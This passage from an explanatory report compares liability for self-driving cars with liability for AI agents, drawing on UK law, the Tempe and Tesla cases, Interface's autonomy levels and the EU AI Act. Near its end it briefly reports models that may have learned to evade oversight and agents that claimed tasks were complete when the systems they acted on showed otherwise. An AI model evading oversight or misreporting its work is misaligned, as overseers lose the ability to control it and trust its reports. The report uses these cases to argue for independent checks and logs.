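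The Law Commission explained in *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced* that this company would face regulatory sanctions if something went wrong. The company does not simply become liable for the driver's offences. Under the Act, a single traffic infraction by an authorised vehicle gives the minister grounds to change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The minister can also demand information and interviews with staff, and a company that withholds the information or gives false answers commits an offence.

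A car that needs no user-in-charge must have a licensed operator overseeing its journey. The operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems, such as a car stopping across a junction with only passengers inside. It is an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. If the vehicle kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

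Compensation is handled separately. The Scottish Law Commission explains that, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a person injured by a vehicle that was driving itself does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. The vehicle's insurer pays, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured cyclist, for example, would not have to find out whether a sensor or a software update had failed. The insurer would have to do that, and the 2024 Act allows rules that make companies share data with insurers.

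Much of this system is not yet operating. The official online text of the 2024 Act marks all of Part 1, which contains the authorisation scheme, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. In June 2025 the Department for Transport announced that it would allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and expected the full Act to take effect from the second half of 2027. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether the division of responsibility works in practice.

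### How a recorder shows who was driving

A user-in-charge who relies on the immunity in a criminal court has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had run out. Few people could do this from memory after a crash, so the car's record would usually be the best evidence.

UN Regulation 157, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets detailed requirements for such a record. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control a vehicle's speed on motorway-type roads. British authorities treat approval under the regulation as only a first step, because the Law Commissions recommended that a vehicle also pass the separate self-driving test before anyone may lawfully use it as self-driving.

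The recorder must log each time the system switches on or off, and whether the driver turned it off with the switch or by steering, braking or accelerating. It must also log each demand to take over and its reason, such as a system failure or a driver who has left the seat. Other entries cover emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, serious faults, and the stop the car performs when nobody responds. Each entry includes the date and a time accurate to within one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version that was running.

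The data must survive a crash of a specified severity and a loss of power, and investigators must be able to read them through a standard socket. The manufacturer must protect the data against tampering and deletion. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first. A UN working group has considered requiring space for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

Suppose a car issues a transition demand at 14:20:05 and gives its user ten seconds to take over. The record could lead to four different results under the British Act:

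| Time of the crash | What the record shows | Position of the person in the driving seat |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20:00 | System on, no demand yet | Immune |
| 14:20:12 | Demand issued, three seconds left | Immune; the car should still be driving safely |
| 14:20:20 | Period over, no response | Open to prosecution, unless the car failed to deal safely with the missed demand |
| 14:20:12 | User took the wheel at 14:20:10 | Driving, but immune if the car's earlier action caused the crash and the user drove as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect |

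Under the last row, a handover just before an unavoidable crash does not shift the blame to the user, so the order of events matters. At 130 km/h a car travels about 36 metres in one second, so a timing error of one second could reverse the order of the handover and the decisive mistake. UNECE therefore requires the recorder to show which of two entries with the same timestamp came first.

A record of this kind shows who was in control, but other evidence, such as sensor data, would be needed to show why the car failed to brake. A UN working party agreed that the data could help to settle liability, although the main purposes were to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, according to its 2022 report, reproduced on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on a recorder for a wider UN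 regulation on automated driving systems.

Regulation 157 goes further than most controls on AI agents in requiring a working recorder. The lane keeping system cannot switch on without one, and if the recorder fails during a journey, the car must prompt the driver to take over. An invoice agent with the same safeguard would stop making payments whenever its logging failed.

The car also checks that the driver is available. If it can no longer confirm this, it gives a warning and issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later. An ordinary approval gate does not check whether the clerk is available.

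### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Uber's automated driving system was controlling the car. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver, was behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and intervene if the system made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber's system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. The board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its safety drivers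 among the contributing factors.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and in 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

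Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

The description fits Vasquez only in part. She could have braked, and watching the road was her job. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, because their attention fades when a machine works correctly for hours. It had also removed a safeguard that did not depend on her attention. The people who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were in a similar position, though with far less at stake.

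The Tempe crash also undermines any rule that assigns liability by level. Uber was developing the car to drive without a human, so it was probably at SAE Level 4 even with a safety driver on board. A rule that holds the company responsible at high levels would have made Uber responsible, but only the safety driver was convicted of a crime.

The British Act would not have protected Vasquez either. Under its self-driving test, a vehicle does not travel autonomously while someone is monitoring it in order to intervene, and an unauthorised prototype gives nobody immunity. Holding the monitor responsible is reasonable if that person can prevent the harm. But it means a company can keep responsibility on an employee by assigning them to monitor the vehicle. The same could happen with an AI agent if a developer or employer adds an approval step mainly to put someone's name next to each action.

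### The driver and the manufacturer in Benavides v. Tesla

The second case involved a car with a lower level of automation. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system at SAE Level 2, so McGee still had to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

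In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned the rest to McGee, which shows that the human does not always bear all the responsibility at low levels. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

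The parties still disagree about what caused the crash. Angulo and the estate argue that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused it and that no defect in the car was to blame (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

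In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla and want the court to overturn the judgment or, failing that, to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. With $42.6 million in compensatory damages, that cap would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million.

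The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* supports Tesla on behalf of several business groups, including an association of property and casualty insurers. The appeal is still undecided, and a jury's verdict in one case does not bind other courts.

If the verdict stands, it will complicate the rule for low levels without reversing it. McGee had to watch the road, and the jury assigned him about two-thirds of the responsibility, but Tesla still had duties over how it designed Autopilot and what it led drivers to believe. If the appeals court instead finds that McGee's recklessness alone caused the crash, the rule will look stronger.

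The Law Commissions foresaw part of this problem, warning that drivers who misunderstand or rely too heavily on assistance features create serious risks. They recommended making it an offence to call a feature "self-driving" without authorisation. Sellers of AI agents could mislead customers in a similar way. For example, a company might advertise an invoice agent as "hands-free accounting" while its contract requires a clerk to check every payment. The advertisement would encourage customers to use the agent at a higher autonomy level than the contract specifies.

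### Five levels of liability for AI agents

In April 2025 the think tank Interface, with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, proposed using automated-driving laws as a model for AI agents. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Interface, 2025) deals mainly with tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation from someone they have no contract with. Tort law already applies to AI software in principle, but Interface argues that agents make it hard to use.

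Suppose the invoice agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, and the supplier loses a contract. The supplier could claim negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. To succeed, it would have to identify a harm the law recognises, connect the harm to a particular person or company, and show that reasonable care would have prevented it.

Each step could fail. The loss is purely financial, which is harder to claim for than a physical injury. The mistake might come from the company that trained the model, the one that connected it to an email account, or the customer that set its permissions. If nobody can explain why the agent sent the email, the supplier will struggle to show what any of them should have done differently.

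Interface proposes tying liability to control. It grades agents from Level 1 to Level 5 by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how much access they have to outside tools and systems. As the user loses control, responsibility moves towards the "developer", a term that for Interface includes everyone who builds the model, the surrounding software or other parts of the agent. A court could hold these companies jointly responsible, so the supplier in the example would not have to work out which of them made the mistake.

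Interface gives two different levels at which responsibility starts to shift from the user to the developer. In the executive summary, the shift starts at Level 3, but in the main text, the user remains responsible until Level 4. In the main text, Interface also considers strict liability, under which someone pays for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution, as the owner of a chemical plant might after a leak.

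| Interface level | Who is liable, in the summary | Who is liable, in the main text | Strict liability, in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Mostly the user | The user | Unlikely to be suitable |
| 3 | Responsibility begins to move to developers | The user | Unlikely to be suitable |
| 4 | Responsibility begins to move to developers | Responsibility moves away from the user | Depends on whether built-in checks reduce the risk enough |
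| 5 | Developers and providers bear more | Responsibility moves away from the user | May be suitable |

The difference affects whom someone harmed by a Level 3 agent would pursue. Under the summary's version, the supplier would have a reason to pursue the developer as well as the company using the agent, whereas under the main text's version it would naturally pursue the company. Courts would also most need guidance at Level 3, because that is where the user and the agent share control most evenly.

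Interface's account of British law adds to the confusion. It describes both the 2018 and 2024 Acts as using levels of autonomy, although the Law Commissions deliberately chose a single threshold. It also says that manufacturers or software developers are directly liable for driving offences, but under the 2024 Act the authorised company faces regulatory sanctions instead. In one passage, it says that users are liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle, and it places users of Level 1 to 3 agents in this position. Under the 2024 Act, however, the user-in-charge has immunity for the driving.

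These errors weaken the claim that car law provides a precedent for five levels, though they do not refute the principle that liability should follow control. Under the British approach, liability would depend on whether a particular person could have prevented a particular action, which may differ between two agents at the same level. Interface's Level 4, for example, can include agents that need a person to approve their plans or sign off transactions. If a clerk knowingly approved the payment that caused the harm, it would be odd to move responsibility away from the clerk's company just because the agent is at Level 4.

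Interface hopes the levels would encourage developers to build better controls. If Level 5 agents carried a stricter standard of care, for instance, a developer might prefer a Level 3 or 4 agent that asks before spending money. But a developer could add approval requests just to move its agent into a level where the user is liable. Such requests would reduce the developer's legal risk even if users approved almost all of them without reading them, which would create more moral crumple zones.

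Interface partly anticipates this by recommending that developers draw on research into how people use computers to build safeguards for cases where human oversight falls short. A court could apply that idea by asking whether an approval step gave the user enough time and information to catch the mistake. An approval step would then do little to protect a developer from liability if the developer knew that people ignored it.

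### What the car scheme has and agents lack

Interface acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Cars can kill people directly, but they operate in a more limited setting than an agent that can use any website. Britain also had no self-driving cars in ordinary use when Interface published its proposal, so nobody could show that the Act gives companies the right incentives or compensates victims quickly.

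A more basic problem is that agents have no authorisation system. The user-in-charge of a car can rely on the government's judgement that the car drives safely without supervision, but a company buying an invoice agent has to judge the product for itself. Interface therefore gives users a larger duty to choose an agent carefully, and developers a larger duty to explain what the agent can do and how safe it is.

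If users were free of liability whenever an agent acted alone, they would have less reason to be careful. A company could remove every approval step, let the agent pay any invoice that arrives, and then argue that it had no control over the result. Interface calls this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. It proposes that both sides remain liable, users for careless decisions to deploy an agent and for poor oversight, and developers for inadequate safeguards and information.

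The British Act is more precise than the model Interface takes from it. It separates the driving from the decision to start the car, so a user-in-charge can be immune for how the car drives but still guilty over the decision to start it. An equivalent rule for the invoice agent might excuse the company for a payment error it had no reason to expect, but not for connecting an untested agent to its main bank account. The rule would also have to cover the settings the company chose, because an agent's user can often raise a payment limit from $1,000 to $50,000 with a few clicks, whereas a car's user cannot lawfully extend the places where the car may drive itself.

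The rules on transition demands would also carry over to agents fairly well. Interface asks what the equivalent should be when an agent needs a person to take over. If the invoice agent finds a suspicious bank account at two in the morning and gives the clerk ten minutes to object, the request would fail the Act's standards, because the clerk is asleep and the agent pays anyway when nobody answers. The request would meet them if the agent held the payment until the clerk was at work and had had time to examine it. Responsibility could then pass to the clerk's company when the clerk had a fair chance to decide, rather than when the agent sent the message.

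Other parts of the scheme would need new institutions. Interface suggests mandatory logs, registers of highly autonomous agents, formal tests before deployment, and insurance that pays victims quickly and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. It also asks whether Level 5 agents should need authorisation for high-risk or open-ended uses. An authority would still have to decide what it was authorising, because a customer may assemble an agent from one company's model, another's software and its own choice of tools, and replace any of them soon afterwards. A car, by contrast, leaves the factory as one product, with one company responsible for its self-driving features.

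## The EU AI Act: duties that follow the use, not the level

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate toys and medical devices. A company that supplies a system for certain sensitive uses must first show that the system meets a set of requirements, and the organisation that uses it must follow the instructions. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties start in stages. EU lawmakers tied most duties to what people use a system for, whereas Reavis and Interface grade agents by autonomy.

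The Act's first definition mentions autonomy, describing an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that works out from its input how to generate outputs, such as recommendations or decisions (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text). An invoice agent fits this definition whether it waits for approval of every payment or pays suppliers overnight unsupervised. The definition doesn't number or describe the levels, so "levels" has its everyday meaning here.

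The Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that supply agents, argues that this was deliberate, because lawmakers wanted a definition they would not have to update as the technology changed. In November 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The European Commission's current position, given in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, is that agents are not a separate category but that the existing definitions cover them. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

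Autonomy has some legal effect in two other places. Oversight of a high-risk system must suit the system's level of autonomy, risks and context. Most agents are built on general-purpose models, which the European Commission can designate as a "systemic risk". The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in that designation, which brings extra duties for the model's developer but not for a company that uses an agent built on the model.

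### How an agent becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's duties on oversight and record-keeping apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can enter this category because it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, such as some medical devices. It can also enter because its use is on a list in Annex III of the Act, which includes critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing, border control and the courts. The results have little to do with how freely an agent acts:

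| Agent | Freedom to act | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays suppliers' invoices | Acts alone within limits | No, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Summarises meetings | Acts alone | No |
| Ranks job applicants | Needs approval for every action | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses | Only advises | Yes, if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside check |

Nannini and colleagues note that an agent used to screen CVs or rank candidates is high-risk however its supplier describes the technology. Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the Annex III list, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but not those that profile people, so the exemption is unlikely to cover an agent that ranks applicants. A supplier that uses the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, as the law firm Steptoe points out.

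Some duties still apply to agents outside the high-risk category. The Act bans harmful manipulation by any AI system, and people who deal directly with an agent must generally be able to find out that it is an AI. For an invoice agent that emails suppliers, that could mean a line in each message saying it was sent by an AI. But the Act's high-risk rules would not require anyone to supervise or log the agent's payments.

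A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because its supplier may not know how customers will use it. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that reads email, searches files and books meetings. A manager uses it to summarise a meeting, and a recruiter asks it which of ten applicants to interview. Only the recruiter's use is on the Annex III list, although the software is the same.

According to Nannini and colleagues, the supplier can deal with this either by excluding employment and other listed uses, both in the contract and by technical means, or by building the whole product to the strictest standard that its foreseeable uses require. A supplier that does neither risks acquiring the duties that go with a high-risk system, or at least a duty to help its customers comply. But to block hiring questions, the assistant would have to detect them among a recruiter's ordinary emails,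 and the stricter standard would make customers who only want meeting summaries pay for controls they don't need.

Forbidding a use in the contract may not be enough either, because the Act determines a system's "intended purpose" partly from its sales materials. A supplier contradicts itself if its terms forbid using the assistant for recruitment but its advertisement shows the assistant picking candidates.

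The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, briefly address agents. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats agents that coordinate linked actions as covered when those actions serve a high-risk purpose. A company therefore could not escape the rules by using separate agents to read CVs, score them and send invitations. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

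### Who is the provider

The Act divides the duties for a high-risk system mainly between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional activity. A company that builds a recruitment agent for its own staff to use is both provider and deployer.

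A deployer can also become a provider without writing any code. Article 25, as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, applies the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market (although a contract can allocate the duties differently), and to anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. According to Nannini and colleagues, the duties also apply to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the office assistant's supplier has properly excluded recruitment and a customer sets the assistant up to rank applicants anyway, the customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must do the required testing and paperwork.

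The Act has no autonomy levels, but a change in a system's autonomy can still have legal consequences under the rule on substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it when first assessing the system, and if it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the intended purpose. For example, a provider might assess its recruitment agent only with an approval gate, which a customer then removes. If the agent's oversight no longer meets the Act's requirements, the customer has probably made a substantial modification and taken on the provider's duties. If the provider had assessed the agent both with and without the gate, the customer could switch between the two settings and remain a deployer.

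### Logs, overseers and the two-person check

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and let the deployer monitor it in use. The degree of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose. For most of these systems, the Act does not list what a log must contain.

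The oversight duty mainly concerns how a system is designed. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to deliver a system that people can oversee effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

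The Act asks for these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so it does not generally require a person to approve each action. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the need for approval depends on the risks the provider finds. Reviewing an action afterwards may sometimes be enough, but a person may have to be able to step in before other actions, particularly irreversible ones.

Biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database, has a stricter rule. If a stadium's system matches a visitor to someone on a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

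The Act's logging requirements are also most specific for these systems. Article 12 requires a record of when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use this record to identify who confirmed the stadium's match, but the list does not include what those two people saw on their screens or how long they looked.

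The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Authority is easy to overlook. For example, a junior recruiter might notice that an agent is rejecting qualified candidates but need a director's permission to switch it off. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis in which Fink warns that an overseer can become a "liability sponge", held responsible for failures they could not realistically have prevented. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, and giving the overseer the power to stop the agent is one protection against it.

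If a deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately. Under the Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a recruitment agent could qualify even if nobody was physically harmed.

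Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers must also keep the logs they control under Articles 16 and 19, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. When a supplier hosts an agent that works in a customer's email system, each company may hold only part of the record of what the agent did.

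### When the duties start

Few of these duties apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems, including recruitment agents, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed the rules to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The date for high-risk AI inside regulated products is now 2 August 2028. The rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI began to apply in August 2026.

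The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements as reasons for amending the Act. The standards are meant to turn broad duties, such as effective oversight, into specifications that engineers can follow. A company that starts work on its recruitment agent today therefore knows what the Act requires, but not in detail what a regulator will accept.

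The Omnibus also softened a general duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure that people working with AI knew enough about it, and now must take measures to support their learning. Article 26 still separately requires competent people to be put in charge of a high-risk system.

### A recruitment agent at two settings

Suppose a company advertises a warehouse job and receives 200 applications. Its recruitment agent compares each CV with the job requirements, ranks the candidates who meet them and emails interview invitations to the top 20. The company bought the agent from a provider that had assessed it for recruitment at two settings.

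At the first setting, a recruiter approves each of the 200 screening results, the ranking and each of the 20 invitations. That makes 221 decisions, and the screening results alone take ten hours at three minutes each. At the second setting, the agent escalates only the 15 applications that score within five points of the pass mark. It decides on the other 185, ranks the candidates and sends the invitations by itself. On the CSA scale, the company has moved the agent from L1 to roughly L3.

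The agent is high-risk at both settings, and the AI Act gives it the same list of duties. What changes is how hard some of them are to meet:

| Duty | Approval of each action | Escalation only |
|---|---|---|
| Notice malfunctions | The recruiter sees every result | The recruiter sees 15 results and needs samples or statistics to find faults in the other 185 |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The recruiter has to stay alert through 221 approvals | The recruiter makes fewer decisions but may assume that the cases the agent never shows are correct |
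| Override or reverse a result | The recruiter can change it before it takes effect | An invitation has already gone out, or a rejected candidate may have taken another job |
| Stop the agent in a safe state | Nothing goes out without approval | Some candidates may have invitations while others wait, so staff need a list of who has what |
| Log events | The recruiter's approvals add to the record | The log may be the only evidence of how 185 people got their results |
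| Keep logs for at least six months | Same | Same |
| Assign a competent overseer with authority | Same | Same |
| Tell candidates about the AI system | Same | Same |

The first setting does not automatically satisfy the Act. In Anthropic's experiment, most people approved a dangerous command, and a recruiter who clicks through 221 requests may be just as likely to approve a bad one. The second setting saves the recruiter about nine hours of screening, and the company might get more useful oversight if the recruiter spent two of those hours checking 40 randomly selected decisions by the agent. But these checks can come too late for a candidate who has already received a rejection.

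The company could therefore treat invitations and rejections differently, because a mistaken invitation wastes an hour of someone's time, while a mistaken rejection can deprive a person of a job. It might let the agent send invitations on its own but hold every rejection for a day so that the recruiter can examine a sample. Nannini and colleagues recommend that software hold only the actions that depend on a pending decision. While 15 applications await the recruiter's decision, the agent can keep screening others, but it should not finalise the ranking, because one of the 15 might belong in the top 20.

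Escalation also needs a trigger that the agent cannot ignore. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may have learned to evade oversight, either from examples in its training data or because its training rewarded evasion, so they argue that an instruction in the prompt is not a reliable control. In the recruitment example, separate software should compare each score with the pass mark and block the agent from deciding borderline cases. The software would still miss a borderline candidate to whom the agent gave a score of 30, which is another reason to check some of the cases that the agent does not escalate.

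The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a separate EU law, does distinguish between the two settings. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. At the second setting, a candidate can lose the chance of a job without anyone looking at the application, so the company would need to show that one of the law's exceptions applies or put a person back into the decision. In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority issued guidance, described by Nannini and colleagues, saying that an organisation that deploys an agent and determines why it uses personal data stays legally responsible for that use, however autonomously the agent works.

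### One turn of the loop in a log

The candidate with application number 117 complains that the agent rejected her even though she has the forklift licence the job requires. To find out what happened, the company has to reconstruct the turn of the observe-decide-act loop in which the agent decided to reject her.

| Item | What the log holds for application 117 | Position under the Act for a recruitment agent |
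|---|---|---|
| Input | The CV text that reached the agent, and the job requirements in force | Not named, but hard to identify a risk without it |
| Model and policy version | The model release, the agent's instructions, its stored memory, the pass mark of 60 and the escalation range of 55 to 65 | Not named; good practice, and hard to identify a substantial modification without it |
| Tool call | The command that changed her status to "rejected", with the time | Not named, but hard to monitor the agent without it |
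| Authority | The rule that lets the agent reject scores below 55 alone, who approved it and when | Good practice |
| Result | The applicant database's confirmation of the change | Not named, but hard to monitor the agent without it |
| Human decision | None here; for an escalated case, the recruiter's name, what they saw and what they decided | Good practice; the Act names the verifier's identity only for biometric identification |

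With these entries, an investigator can see that the CV had two pages, that the agent received only the first, and that the licence was on the second. The agent gave the incomplete CV a score of 48 and rejected it under a valid rule. The fault lies in the software that extracted the text, and the company can search the log for other two-page CVs. If the log didn't include the input, the same rejection might look like bias in the model or a mistake in the pass mark.

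The third column is partly a matter of judgement, because Article 12 sets out the purposes of a log without listing its contents. A provider could argue that it doesn't need one of these items if its log serves those purposes without it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* links engineering methods to the same purposes, such as logging inputs and outputs to meet the duty to identify risky situations. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, recommends recording which model and policy version were active. It also recommends human approval before any action that could affect someone's employment, which is stricter than the Act.

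Nannini and colleagues also take a stricter view of human decisions, arguing that to show oversight took place, and was not merely possible, a provider needs a record of each proposed action, who received it, what that person decided and why. Article 12 does not spell this out for recruitment. The advice is still sensible for the 15 escalated applications, because an empty field could mean that the recruiter agreed with the agent or never opened the case.

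The result should come from the system the agent acted on, not from the agent. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks although the underlying system showed otherwise. For example, the email server's confirmation is better evidence that the recruitment agent sent an invitation than the agent's own record.

Complete logs create a privacy risk because they would hold 200 people's CVs. The six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the company may have good reason to delete the CVs early. It could keep only a digital fingerprint of each file, which proves whether a CV that the candidate produces later is the same one. But if she no longer has the file, the fingerprint won't show what the agent read.

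### Agents whose behaviour drifts

A log of individual decisions can fail to show a gradual change in an agent's behaviour. Suppose the recruitment agent keeps a memory of the recruiter's past choices, which show that this recruiter seldom interviews people with career gaps. Over six months, the agent ranks such candidates lower and lower. Nobody has updated the model or changed a setting, yet the agent no longer behaves as it did when the provider assessed it.

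Nannini and colleagues distinguish the recruitment agent's drift from two other kinds of change. An agent that chooses among tools the provider tested and documented is working as planned, even if its choices vary from day to day. An agent whose model keeps training on new applications may count as substantially modified if the provider did not plan and test for that training. The recruitment agent's drift is the hardest case because there is no moment at which anyone modified it, while EU product law treats a modification as an event, such as a software update. This also makes Article 25 hard to apply, since it transfers the provider's duties to whoever makes a substantial modification, and here it is unclear who that would be.

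They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot lawfully go on the EU market at present if nobody can trace its drift. They reason that the provider must show that the agent stays within the behaviour the provider assessed, and cannot do so without being able to detect departures from it. The agent therefore fails, they argue, the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale.

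Article 12 supports much of this conclusion, because it requires logs that help to identify a substantial modification. A provider with no means of noticing one would struggle to comply. However, the article requires only traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator might accept regular tests instead of a log that can replay every change in the agent's memory. The conclusion also applies only to adaptive agents that are high-risk and whose drift cannot be traced.

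Nannini and colleagues, writing in April 2026, described their conclusion as the current legal position. That timing is out of date, because the requirements they rely on will not apply to recruitment agents until December 2027. Until then, their conclusion is better read as a warning to providers than as a ban already in force.

They propose saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference exceeds a set threshold. For the recruitment agent, the provider could run the same 100 test CVs every month. If between 38 and 42 usually pass, 41 is probably normal variation, but 29 needs an explanation. The provider could then restore an earlier copy of the memory and rerun the test. If about 40 pass, the memory caused the drift.

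This is feasible for one agent with a narrow job if the test CVs include the people it might treat unfairly. If none of them has a career gap, the monthly result could stay at 40 while the agent's real decisions got worse. For groups of agents that work together, Nannini and colleagues say that nobody has yet published adequate methods for evaluating drift. A provider could follow their advice on snapshots and still be unable to prove that such a system's behaviour had stayed within bounds. The most cautious option is to remove the source of the drift, for instance by clearing the agent's memory after each vacancy, but the agent would then also forget useful corrections.

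### Whether the Act should add autonomy levels

The invoice agent is the best reason to add autonomy levels to the law. At CSA L3 it could pay out $170,000 a day without anyone approving individual payments, yet the Act's rules on logs and oversight do not cover it. Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, can require such software to be secure against attackers. But Nannini and colleagues find that no EU law requires such an agent, before its release, to be safe for people in normal operation. A rule that applied above a certain level of autonomy could fill that gap.

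Levels could help with general-purpose agents too. The supplier of the office assistant cannot predict every use, but it knows whether the assistant can send emails or spend money without asking. The EU could base some basic duties on that independence, such as providing a log and a stop button, and add the high-risk duties when someone uses the assistant for recruitment. Levels might also help companies work out what oversight is "commensurate with" an agent's autonomy.

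A low autonomy level does not make a sensitive use safe. The recruitment agent can discriminate at CSA L1 if the recruiter approves whatever it proposes. Like Interface's liability levels, lighter duties at lower levels would also give providers a reason to add approval requests that nobody reads. The current Act avoids this for high-risk systems because adding approval requests does not remove the duties.

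Lawmakers would also have to choose a scale, and the choice matters because the invoice agent with full approval is at L1 on one and Level 3 on another. They would then need a way to verify a product's level when users can change that level in seconds. Nannini and colleagues think the same type of decision may need different oversight at different times, for instance when a score falls close to the pass mark, and a fixed level cannot reflect that.

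It would be easier to add autonomy levels to technical standards than to the Act, because experts can revise a standard without amending the law. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European standard on risk management already lists autonomy as something providers should consider, and that an international standard on AI terminology contains a table of automation levels. But European standards of this kind set out how to meet duties that the Act already imposes, so they could make oversight of the recruitment agent more precise without bringing the invoice agent under the Act's high-risk rules.

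Filling that gap would require an amendment, though not necessarily one with numbered levels. The EU could add a short list of actions to the existing list of uses. Any business agent that can spend money, delete records or send messages to outsiders without a person's approval would then need logs and a way to stop it. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum spending amount so that the rule did not cover every script that renews a subscription.

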